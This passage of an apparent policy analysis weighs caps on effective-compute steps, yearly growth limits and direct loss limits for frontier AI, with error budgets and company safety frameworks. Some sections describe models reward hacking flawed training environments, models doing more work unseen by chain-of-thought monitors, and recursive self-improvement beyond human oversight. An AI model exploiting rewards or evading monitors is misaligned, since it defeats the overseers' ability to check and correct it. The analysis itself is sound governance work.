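Mlodozeniec and Frei also offer a way to report the ambiguity. Their program divides the possible values of the floor, height and exponent into boxes and calculates the best fit that any curve in each box could achieve. It discards boxes that cannot come close to the best overall fit and splits the others into smaller ones. The remaining boxes give a guaranteed highest and lowest prediction. For a curve with three fitted numbers, like the reference curve here, each end of the range took less than a minute to calculate. A regulator could therefore ask a developer for the range of step sizes given by all nearly optimal curves, instead of a single figure.

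### Luck in the training run

Two runs with the same recipe and the same compute don't end at the same loss, because developers start from random parameters and shuffle the training text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the losses of five repeated runs of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.008, which would be 26% of effective compute in the worked example. Varying only the starting parameters or only the order of the text gave almost as large a standard deviation. These runs used only 200 million tokens, so the figure may be quite different for a frontier model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes repeating large runs as too expensive and suggests measuring how much the results vary between the last few saved versions of a single run.

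Whether this luck counts as an error depends on when the developer calculates effective compute. If a finished model has a low loss through luck, it still predicts text better, so its higher effective compute is correct. Before training, though, luck makes the forecast uncertain, and a developer that planned runs to land exactly on the cap would exceed it about half the time. Luck also affects the reference curve, because each model in the ladder is usually trained only once. Mlodozeniec and Frei list this as a limitation of their analysis.

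### A rough error budget

These results are enough to estimate how accurately a careful developer could measure a step. The table uses the curve from the worked example and an old model with a loss of 2.00. It assumes an error of 0.005 in the new model's loss and takes the error in the floor, 0.03, from Besiroglu and colleagues. Their standard errors for the two exponents imply an error of about 5% in the combined exponent.

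| Source of error | Step of 2 | Step of 4 | Step of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, 0.005 | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Floor, 0.03 | 7% | 15% | 27% |
| Exponent, 5% | 3% | 7% | 12% |
| One standard deviation in total | factor of 1.16 | factor of 1.24 | factor of 1.40 |

The totals treat the three errors as independent. Errors in the floor and the exponent tend to offset each other, so the total for a step of 10 is probably somewhat too high. But the totals leave out contamination of the test text, a poorly chosen formula and mistakes like the one in the Chinchilla fit.

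The table omits some errors because they cancel when the developer measures both models on one curve. These include errors in the height of the curve, any constant percentage error in the ladder's FLOP and most of the effect of an unusually easy test text. An error cancels only partly if it affects both models but not the ladder, which can happen if the developer has changed its evaluation software since fitting the curve. An error of 0.01 in both losses then changes a step of 10 by 9%, compared with 31% if it affects only the new model. An error in the exponent doesn't cancel, and neither does the effect of anything that favours one model, such as a change in the training mix.

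Errors in the losses also cancel over time. If the developer measures one model's loss too low, the step to that model looks too large and the next step looks too small by the same factor, provided the developer uses the same curve for both. An error in the exponent, however, repeats with every step.

### Disagreements that measurement cannot settle

More runs and a longer test text reduce random error, but they don't remove the disagreement between two people who define effective compute differently. In the earlier example, the same fall in loss was a step of 10 on a curve with an exponent of 0.15 and a step of 18 on a curve with an exponent of 0.12. The steps would differ even if both people knew their exponents exactly. The gap between a step based on loss and one based on benchmarks can be much larger.

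The rule has to name the reference recipe, the test text and the formula for the curve, so that such differences no longer affect whether a developer has complied. Adding them to the error bar would be a mistake, because there is no true value between 10 and 18 that a wider margin would be more likely to include. A regulator could even prescribe a value for the floor, since no data determine it well. Every developer using that test text would then calculate its steps in the same way, and the error in the floor would no longer count towards the error budget. The prescribed value might still be wrong, which would make the cap tighter or looser than its drafters intended, but everyone would know what it required. JCGM (2012), a guide from the international committee that writes standards for measurement, similarly treats a limit as a fixed number when calculating whether an item complies, and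 keeps doubts about whether the limit is set correctly out of the measurement error.

### False accusations and missed violations

Even once the definition is settled, a regulator can accuse a developer whose true step was within the cap (which JCGM calls false rejection) or clear one whose true step was above it (false acceptance). If the regulator only compares the measured step with the cap, either mistake can have a probability of up to 50% when the measurement is very close to the cap.

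A guard band, a margin between the cap and the result that the regulator acts on, reduces one risk and increases the other. To be 95% confident that the true step is below a cap of $k$, the regulator must require

$$S_{\text{measured}} \le \frac{k}{s^{1.64}}$$

where $s$ is one standard deviation expressed as a factor. The number 1.64 comes from the bell curve, which has 5% of its area more than 1.64 standard deviations above the middle. Errors in a step multiply, so the bell curve applies to the logarithm of the step.

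The margin can also go above the cap. In JCGM's example, a radar gun has an error of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit should ticket only drivers measured at 107 km/h or more. With a cap on steps, a regulator that wanted 95% confidence would penalise a developer only if the measured step exceeded $k \times s^{1.64}$.

The next table shows both rules for a cap of 4. It also gives the probability that a compliant developer with a true step of 3 fails the first rule, and the probability that a noncompliant developer with a true step of 6 passes the second.

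| One standard deviation | Clear only below | True step of 3 fails | Penalise only above | True step of 6 escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.1 | 3.4 | 8% | 4.7 | 0.5% |
| Factor of 1.24 | 2.8 | 62% | 5.7 | 41% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 2.05 | 83% | 7.8 | 74% |
| Factor of 2 | 1.3 | 89% | 12.5 | 86% |

If the error is a factor of 1.1, either rule works well. At a factor of 1.5, the strict rule effectively lowers a cap of 4 to about 2, and the lenient rule lets most developers take a step of 6 without penalty. The third row also shows that the choice of rule could matter more than whether the cap is 4 or 8.

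The strict rule seems to suit the purpose of a cap better. A false rejection delays a model or forces the developer to make it smaller, while a missed violation could allow the kind of jump the cap is meant to prevent. The strict rule also rewards accuracy, since a developer that reduces its error from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 1.1 can raise its measured step from 2.05 to 3.4. But a developer would benefit just as much from claiming a smaller error as from achieving one, and Hoffmann and colleagues reported error bars forty times too small even though they had no incentive to. The regulator would have to calculate the error bars itself or prescribe how developers calculate them. It should probably still apply the speeding-ticket standard before fining anyone.

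### The precision each cap requires

JCGM describes a rule for checking measuring instruments that gives a reasonable minimum standard. Two standard deviations should be no more than a third of the largest error the instrument may have. For a cap, the corresponding distance runs from no step at all, a ratio of 1, to the cap itself. On a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation should then be at most a sixth of that distance, or a factor of $k^{1/6}$:

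| Cap | Largest acceptable standard deviation | Measured step allowed at that precision | Standard deviation in the error budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Factor of 1.12 | 1.65 | Factor of 1.16 |
| 4 | Factor of 1.26 | 2.7 | Factor of 1.24 |
| 10 | Factor of 1.47 | 5.3 | Factor of 1.40 |

By this standard, a careful developer could measure its steps accurately enough for a cap of 10 and, barely, for a cap of 4. A cap of 2 would need more accuracy than the budget provides. To reach it, the developer would have to reduce the error in the loss from 0.005 to about 0.003. Improving the curve would not help much, because most of the error in a small step comes from the loss.

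An outsider could not meet the standard for any of the three caps. If the error for one particular model is a factor of 2, the outsider would have to measure a step below 3.2 to be confident that the developer kept to a cap of 10. For a cap of 2, the measured step would have to be below 0.64, so the new model would have to look clearly worse than the old one.

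## A limit per model or a limit per year

A cap on the step from one model to the next still lets a developer take several steps in quick succession. A regulator could limit growth per year instead, or combine the two limits.

### The multiples companies have used

AI companies have chosen multiples of effective compute for deciding when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The smallest was a doubling, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI planned to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or its researchers had made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It set no fixed time interval and gave no reason for choosing a doubling. A breakthrough should already increase effective compute, so the breakthrough trigger was either redundant or a precaution against measuring effective compute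 badly.

Anthropic tested its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute. It reasoned that a developer trying to stop short of a dangerous capability could overshoot it, because companies train models in discrete sizes and a serious test takes time and often requires fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore made its sixfold buffer between a warning and real danger larger than the interval between tests. A model that fell just short of a warning at one test would have 4 times as much effective compute at the next, which left a factor of 1.5 for training to continue while the tests ran. Anthropic thought that more dangerous models might need a test after every doubling.

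In the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind was "aiming to" test after every sixfold rise in effective compute. It estimated that this corresponded to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. That fits the rule that parameters and training text should grow equally, since the square root of 6 is about 2.4. The tests were also meant to give a warning while effective compute was still at least six times below the dangerous level. Because the interval between tests was as large as this minimum buffer, a model that just missed triggering a warning at one test could be almost at the dangerous level by the next.

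Like Anthropic, Google set a three-month interval to catch gains from fine-tuning. The interval made both companies test sooner, whereas a yearly limit on effective compute would make a developer wait.

None of these multiples limited how much stronger a new model could be. Under Anthropic's policy, the company could train a model with 64 times the effective compute of the last one if it tested at 4, 16 and 64 times and found nothing alarming. It would pause only if a test result was alarming and the necessary safeguards weren't ready. Google made a similar commitment but could add further tests or other safeguards instead of pausing. OpenAI based its restrictions on a model's risk rating after safeguards. It would not deploy a model rated above "medium" or continue developing one rated above "high".

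Anthropic's experience suggests that frequent thorough testing is difficult. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. The three-month schedule had also led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, so the company extended it to six months. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the new version, objected that Anthropic now promised only to check "routinely" whether six months or a fourfold rise had passed since its last comprehensive assessment.

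The companies now organise their safety checks mainly around releases, stages of development and judgements about capability. Anthropic has replaced the fourfold trigger with regular risk reports. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company tests a new frontier model before its first external release. It also tests a later version if that version has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier case for the model's safety.

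OpenAI's approach is still changing. The company writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, it set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

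A regulator can't learn much from these policies about the right size for a cap. The companies chose 2, 4 and 6 as intervals between tests, without evidence that steps of those sizes were safe.

### How steps compound

If a rule permits a step of $k$ per model and a developer trains $n$ models in a year, effective compute can grow by

$$G = k^n$$

If a cap limits each model to 4 times the effective compute of the last, effective compute can grow 4 times in a year with one new model, 16 times with two and 256 times with four. Even a cap of 2, which a developer would struggle to measure accurately enough to apply, allows growth of 16 times with four models and 4,096 times with twelve.

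Models can follow one another quickly. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. A cap of 4 per model would have allowed Google's effective compute to grow 256-fold in that time, if each of the four models had used the whole cap. The real growth was presumably far smaller, since a company can release several versions or sizes of what is essentially one model.

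The supply of chips and ideas also limits growth. Anthropic's example of a normal year is a ninefold rise in effective compute. A developer growing at that rate through two equal steps a year would take threefold steps, so a fourfold cap would never slow it down. If it made two years' progress in one, an 81-fold rise, it could still comply by training four models that year in threefold steps. A cap per model therefore prevents sudden jumps but does little to control the overall pace.

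A minimum interval between models would turn a cap per model into a limit per year. If each model can have at most $k$ times the effective compute of the last, and models are at least $T$ months apart, effective compute can grow by a factor of at most $k^{12/T}$ a year. A cap of 4 and an interval of six months would therefore allow 16 times a year. Anthropic's trouble with its three-month schedule is some evidence that a much shorter interval would not leave enough time for good tests.

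### A limit per year and the 0.2 OOMs proposal

A yearly limit controls the pace directly. If effective compute may grow by a factor of $g$ a year, a model released $t$ years after an earlier one may have up to $g^t$ times as much, however many models come between them. But a longer gap between models permits a larger step. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out 2.8 years apart, so a limit of a factor of 10 a year would have allowed a single step of a factor of about 600 between them.

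*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 post, was an early proposal for a yearly limit. An OOM is an order of magnitude, so the target would let the size of training runs grow by a factor of $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.58, each year. Training runs could double in size every 18 months and grow a hundredfold in a decade. At the time, they were growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, a factor of 3.2. The post presents the figure as a shared goal, like the 2°C target for global warming, and leaves open which policies would achieve it.

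The target is a single ceiling for everyone, not a limit on each developer's growth. It starts from $10^{24}$ FLOP in 2022:

$$\text{ceiling} = 10^{24} \times 10^{0.2\,(\text{year} - 2022)}$$

This gives $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for 2026 and $10^{26}$ for 2032. The post uses a past starting date so that nobody could get a higher ceiling by delaying the negotiations. But GPT-4 had already exceeded the ceiling. The post estimates GPT-4's compute at $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which means OpenAI should have waited until March 2029 to release it. One commenter thought the ceiling should start from the existing frontier, because otherwise every developer without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029.

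The yearly figures come from a trend in raw FLOP. The post suggests measuring an "effective training footprint", which would multiply a model's FLOP to account for any major algorithmic innovation and add the FLOP of any model it was built on. It does not say how to treat the many smaller improvements. Suppose training recipes become 3 times as efficient each year. If none of that gain counted toward the footprint, effective compute could grow by $1.58 \times 3$, or about 4.8 times, a year, and would quadruple in 11 months instead of three years. If all of it counted, developers would have to cut their raw FLOP by almost half every year.

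The second reading would also let unused chips accumulate, which another commenter wanted to avoid. This happens when a limit grows more slowly than the supply of chips, and it lets someone who breaks the rule make a bigger jump. The commenter therefore wanted the limit to grow slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. A limit on raw FLOP that doubles every 18 months meets that condition, but one that halves every year does not.

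Other comments proposed a "basket" of leading benchmarks to account for better algorithms. The simplest version would cap the yearly rise in average scores at a set percentage. The post's author compared this with measuring inflation and leaned towards a direct limit on training compute, adjusted using the basket. Adjusting the limit this way is close to calculating effective compute from benchmark scores.

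The adjustment seems better than limiting the scores themselves. A rise from 50% to 75% is a 50% increase, while a rise from 90% to 99% is only a 10% increase, even though it removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. The commenter who suggested the basket also saw that developers might move into areas it did not cover. They proposed testing existing large models in each new area and letting scores grow from that low starting point at the same rate as the rest of the basket.

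### Combining the two limits

A combined rule can prevent both a rapid series of steps and a large jump after a wait:

$$E_{\text{new}} \le E_{\text{old}} \times \min(k,\, g^t)$$

Here $t$ is the time in years between the two models. The smaller of the two limits applies. The table compares the rules over two years, with $k = 4$ and $g = 10$, for developers that use their full allowance. Each entry gives the step size, with total growth in brackets.

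| Models trained | Cap of 4 per model | Limit of 10 per year | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after two years | 4 (4) | 100 (100) | 4 (4) |
| One a year | 4 (16) | 10 (100) | 4 (16) |
| One every six months | 4 (256) | 3.2 (100) | 3.2 (100) |
| One every three months | 4 (65,536) | 1.8 (100) | 1.8 (100) |

The two limits are equal when

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

which is 7.2 months for these values. Before that point the yearly limit applies, and after it the cap per model does. Four models in seven weeks could have raised effective compute by only 36% in total, instead of 256-fold.

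The combined rule favours developers that train models often. A developer that trains one model a year can increase its effective compute fourfold a year, while one that trains two can increase it tenfold. This is partly intended, since it encourages smaller steps. But a developer could train an intermediate model purely to qualify for another step, and learn almost nothing from it. Whether that works depends on what counts as a model.

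The dates need a definition too. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. A limit of 10 times a year allows an increase of 3.8 times in seven months, so a developer that could count from the end of one model's training to the release of the next would gain almost a whole step. The rule should use the same milestone for both models. The end of training is the better choice, because a company can use a model internally long before releasing it.

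### Which models count

Google treats different versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. This seems reasonable for organising tests, especially as Google also checks later versions for new capabilities, but it would be a poor way to decide which models a cap covers. OpenAI reportedly built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, so all three would count as one model under Google's definition, and even a cap based on benchmark scores would not apply to the large gains between them.

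A narrow definition is more useful for deciding which earlier model can serve as the baseline. Without one, a developer could stop a training run at 4 times its last model's effective compute, call the result a new model, and resume training the next day, now allowed to reach 16 times the original baseline. Under Google's definition, the models before and after the pause would count as the same model.

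A cap needs to define which models it covers and which can serve as a baseline for the next step. It should cover every version a developer trains, including internal ones, but accept a version as a baseline only if the developer has gained experience with it, because the case for small steps depends on finding faults in one model before training the next. A regulator could require the developer to complete a set of tests and use the version for several months, perhaps six, before it counts as a baseline. This rule would allow a reasoning model built on an old base to qualify while excluding a copy saved partway through a training run.

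An internal model could serve as a baseline if the developer gave a regulator a risk analysis of it. Anthropic already commits to publishing such an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly.

If several earlier models qualify, the most recent is not always a sensible one to measure from. Suppose a developer follows its flagship with a small model that has a tenth of the effective compute. An exact copy of the flagship would count as a step of 10 times from the small model. If a developer instead released a minor update a month before its next main model and had to measure from the update, the combined rule would allow a step of only 1.2 times.

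Letting the developer choose any qualifying model as the baseline solves both problems without loosening the yearly limit. Suppose the first model has an effective compute of 1 and an update released six months later has 2. After a year, the developer could count from the first model and reach 4, or count from the update and reach 6.3. Both are below the 10 that steady growth at the yearly limit would allow. Because the baseline must have been tested and used, the developer also can't choose an abandoned model it has little experience with.

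A new company has no earlier model, so the formula sets no limit for it. The regulator could let it start at the level of models that other companies have had in public use for a year. The public would have some experience with models of that strength, although the company would not. A single ceiling for everyone, as in the 2023 proposal, avoids this gap and lets weaker developers catch up, but they might do so in one very large step. With limits based on each developer's own models, a company that starts with 10 times another's effective compute will stay 10 times ahead if both grow at the maximum rate.

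### Unused allowance

A developer might use less than the rule permits, either because it trains a smaller model or because it waits. Suppose it takes a step of 2 after six months, when the yearly limit of 10 would have allowed 3.2. If the unused part expires, its next step six months later can be at most 3.2, for a total increase of 6.3 times over the year. If the unused part carries over, the next step can be 4, the most the cap per model allows, for a total of 8 times.

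Letting developers carry over unused allowance seems fairer and removes the pressure to use all of it every time. But unlimited carryover would again allow many steps in quick succession. After a three-year pause, a developer could increase effective compute 1,000-fold, in five steps of about fourfold each. If the baseline rule required six months of experience with each model, the five steps would take at least two years from first to last. Without that requirement, they might take a few weeks.

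The regulator could limit the saved allowance to a single step of $k$. Computer networks control traffic with a similar allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a fixed maximum. After three years, the developer could take one step of 4 and would then have to wait 7.2 months for another full one. Growth over any $t$ years could not exceed $k \times g^t$, or 40 times in one year with the values in the table. That is four times what steady growth would allow, because the developer could begin the year with a full step saved.

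### How measurement errors accumulate

A cap per model checks each step separately, so small errors can add up to a large excess over a year without any single step looking suspicious. Suppose one standard deviation is a factor of 1.24, as in the error budget for a step of 4. If the errors of four steps are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by a factor of $1.24^{\sqrt{4}}$, or about 1.5. If the developer understates every step by 1.24, the errors compound to $1.24^4$, or about 2.4, and the true growth is about 600 times instead of the reported $4^4 = 256$. A mistake in the curve's exponent or a consistently biased test text could cause the same understatement at every step.

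Under a yearly limit with a fixed starting point, only the first and last measurements matter, however many models come between them, as long as the developer reads both off the same curve. The disadvantage of any fixed reference is that the extrapolation gets longer every year unless the regulator renews the starting point and the curve.

A yearly limit also turns an error in effective compute into an error in time. Under a limit of 10 times a year, understating effective compute by a factor of 1.24 lets a developer finish a model about five weeks early. Under the 0.2 OOMs target, the same error lets the developer finish almost six months early. A slower limit therefore requires more accurate measurement, though a developer close to the limit can comply simply by waiting.

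The combined rule is hardest to apply when a developer trains models frequently. A developer that trains one every three months may increase effective compute by a factor of 1.8 at each step, and the earlier error budget implies a standard deviation of about a factor of 1.15 for steps of that size. With the guard band for 95% confidence, its measured steps would have to stay below 1.4. Four such steps would multiply to only 4 a year, although the rule nominally allows 10. For models two weeks apart, the permitted step is about 1.09. An error of 0.005 in the new model's loss would shift the measured step by more than the permitted increase, so the developer could not show that it had complied.

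The regulator could reduce this problem by applying the yearly limit's guard band to the whole year's growth, measured on one curve, rather than to each step. In the error budget, one standard deviation for tenfold total growth is a factor of 1.40, so the measured total could be as high as 5.8 instead of 4. The cap per model would keep its own guard band, which limits a measured step to 2.8 when the cap is 4. A developer could therefore use the year's full measured allowance in two steps of about 2.4 each.

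## Limiting the loss directly

A developer that reads effective compute off a reference curve is only restating a loss on another scale. A regulator could therefore skip the conversion and limit the loss itself. On a given curve, a cap of $k$ on the step is the same rule as

$$L_{\text{new}} \ge L_\infty + (L_{\text{old}} - L_\infty)\,k^{-\alpha}$$

In the worked example, where the old model has a loss of 2.000, a cap of 4 forbids any new model with a loss below 1.944. The rule could set that limit directly.

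### What a limit on loss saves and gives up

The developer would no longer need a reference recipe, a ladder of small models trained with it, or estimates of the exponent and the floor. It would still need a ladder for the new recipe, to forecast whether a planned run's loss will stay above the limit.

The measurement is also more precise without the curve. In the error budget for a step of 4, the curve's floor and exponent together contributed slightly more error than the loss did. If only the 0.005 error in the loss remains, a developer can show with 95% confidence that it complied as long as its measured loss is at least 1.952. That loss corresponds to a step of 3.2, whereas under effective compute the measured step could be at most 2.8 for the same confidence.

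Uncertainty about the curve still matters, because the regulator has to choose between a loss limit of 1.944 and, say, 1.90, and can't tell how large an improvement either limit permits without some estimate of the curve.

A limit on loss also lacks a consistent scale, because the same drop in loss takes a larger multiple of effective compute as loss falls. Suppose a rule let each new model lower its predecessor's loss by 0.056. From a loss of 2.000, that drop is a fourfold step in effective compute. From 1.900 it is a step of about 9, and from 1.800 a step of about 240. The regulator would have to keep shrinking the permitted drop, and would need to know the loss floor to decide how fast. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not linearly. Equal ratios of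 effective compute may not be equal gains in capability either, but they at least have a consistent meaning as multiples of compute.

Limiting the loss directly also makes developers harder to compare. A tenfold step measured with a shared public reference recipe would mean the same thing at every company, but losses that each company measures on its own code aren't comparable. Mowshowitz thinks this is acceptable at first, because how each company's own losses change over time matters most. A shared test text, with losses converted to bits per byte, would later make the levels comparable too.

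### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki's proposal, published on 22 November, would set a level of loss at which everyone stops, rather than limit each step. Developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He also wants companies to agree on how to evaluate the stronger models, and how to attack the safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses them.

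Pachocki chose loss because he thinks surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction. If so, a single measure could track those capabilities no matter how much of the research AI systems do themselves. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

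That window may be close. OpenAI had already reached a loss of 0.76. At the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured after February 2026, the loss would fall to 0.70 in less than five months. At the earlier rate, it would take almost three years.

Some evidence supports tying a loss limit to monitoring in particular. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results showing that models with lower base-model loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning. A monitor that reads written reasoning would then miss more of what the model is doing. However, a limit on loss alone would not control the effect of architecture. According to draganover, changes in architecture can increase this ability further, and GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a design that passes its data through the same layers several times.

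Pachocki names four difficulties with using perplexity: companies' figures are hard to compare, a loss is detached from the evaluations developers can act on, perplexity does not account for advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI says chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, although such reasoning was behind much of the company's progress before 2026.

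Davidmanheim's objection about tokenizers is a case of the comparison problem. Three OpenAI employees (Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam) replied that an adjustment was easy and that the company was not making a specific proposal. Davidmanheim objected that a good-faith attempt at a common rule should not leave rivals to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair. That is a reasonable complaint about how OpenAI presented the idea, but not a reason to reject a loss limit, since the correction is simple arithmetic.

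The milestone may be harder to define than the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If that is right, companies that kept to the agreement would either stay at the first limit for a long time or accept weak evidence. A cap on steps avoids this problem because the next model can go ahead by default, but that means it can go ahead even if monitoring has got worse.

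### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan agrees with much of this. In his reply of 4 December he called Pachocki's disclosure valuable and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. He also values loss as a forecasting tool, but doesn't think it works as the only basis for a limit. He gives three reasons: it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and limiting it could push them towards a more dangerous kind of training.

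Loss doesn't reflect the gains between GPT-4o and o3, or between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually sets a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. A model with a low loss should have at least a certain level of capability, but one with a higher loss may be just as capable after enough reinforcement learning. A limit requires an upper bound because it is meant to guarantee that the models it permits are not too capable.

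Kaplan worries that research would shift, with companies pretraining smaller models and putting much more effort into reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, each of which combines a task with a way of scoring the model's attempts. If the scoring has a flaw, a model can earn rewards by exploiting it, and training then reinforces that behaviour. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

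This is good evidence that reinforcement learning is risky, but weaker evidence that a loss limit would make things worse overall. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to scale up reinforcement learning, so the limit would only add to an existing shift. It would also slow progress from pretraining. If Ivanov's result for open-weight models applies here, the overall pace of progress could fall by up to half. Whether this slowdown is worth some additional reinforcement learning depends on how much riskier a FLOP of reinforcement learning is than a FLOP of pretraining, which nobody seems to have measured.

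Instead of relying on loss alone, Kaplan would also track:

- the model's overall capability after all its training, for example with the ECI
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

He wants outside evaluators embedded in the companies to verify these figures for models the public cannot use. According to *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

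The measurements would support Amodei's proposal that a company wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it internally for AI research. This would restrict how a company uses a strong model rather than how strong the model may be. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement.

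Kaplan's measure of evasion fits Pachocki's own milestone better than loss does. If the reason for stopping is that people can't monitor the models, a direct test of monitoring should help decide both when to stop and when to resume. But such a test needs a trained model, whereas a developer can forecast loss before a run begins, so the two measures would be more useful together.

### Making a model's loss look worse

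Developers usually want to make their models look better than they are, which is hard to do with loss unless the test text leaks into the training data. Under a limit on loss, they would want to make their models look worse, which is easy. Kaplan thinks changes to the training set-up or the evaluation format could raise the measured loss at almost no cost, without weakening the model.

In an analysis published on 2 December by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. That model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Since the loss averages $-\ln p_i$ over all tokens, a single Z in the test text would make the loss infinite.

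A developer could do the same thing less obviously. In the worked example, the new model's loss of 1.912 corresponds to a step of 10. If the developer trained the model to give one token in 500 a probability of one in a million, its loss would rise to about 1.936 and the step would appear to be 5. If the developer did this to one token in 100, the loss would rise to about 2.03 and the model would look weaker than its predecessor.

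Changing the model's confidence would also work. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity, because a more confident model needs a matching increase in accuracy to achieve that. On a test where every question has two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.33. A model that is right 92% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99.9% has a loss of 0.55.

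An auditor could undo some of these tricks fairly easily. If a developer has made a model overconfident by scaling up all its scores before converting them into probabilities, the auditor can find and use the scaling that gives the lowest loss. For suppressed tokens, Larsen and colleagues suggest a short round of additional training to restore abilities the developer has hidden. They also suggest that auditors read the training code and inspect the data.

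Changes that have an innocent explanation are harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues mention a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in blanks, instead of the next token. Its loss on next-token prediction might be poor even though nobody intended to cheat. Some training data might also raise the loss in a way that further training could not easily reverse. A rule would need a procedure for such cases, since it couldn't list every training method in advance.

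People disagree about how serious this is mostly because they disagree about what developers are willing to do. Stein-Perlman thinks it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a particular dataset would be trivial, but considers the loss of a pretrained model harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Larsen and colleagues expect outsiders to notice egregious gaming, after which the companies could amend the standard. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan thinks regulatory scrutiny might also deter gaming. These replies are convincing for crude tricks, but less so for a small, deniable increase of 0.02, which was enough to halve the step in the example.

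### Better algorithms waiting behind the limit

Larsen and colleagues' other main worry is that unused algorithms would accumulate, since companies would continue their research while the limit was in force. Companies could use new methods to reach the permitted loss with less compute, but not to go below it. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries about this backlog. Stein-Perlman expects that China would steal the accumulated algorithms and that this would probably end the slowdown suddenly.

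*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that a limit on large training runs would do little to stop this research. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used by the experiments in each innovation's original paper. The transformer took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP uses 2.5 million times as much. Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount, because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work and researchers could test them without training a full model.

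Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on the compute used for experiments. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of them. A limit on loss would restrict experiments much less, because small experimental models have high losses and never come near the limit.

However, the compute that researchers use for new methods is rising. Among innovations that used more than negligible FLOP, it grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about $10^{24}$ FLOP, still only 1% of a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run.

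These figures probably understate the compute required, because Barnett could count only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts and many later tests at larger scale. The larger tests matter because some methods help mainly in large models, and a company under a loss limit could not try them at full size. Some of the methods it accumulated would therefore be unproven, and some of those would turn out not to work. Barnett's list also includes ways of using chips more efficiently, which don't improve a model's loss for a given number of FLOP. Given the study's findings, though, useful discoveries seem very unlikely to stop.

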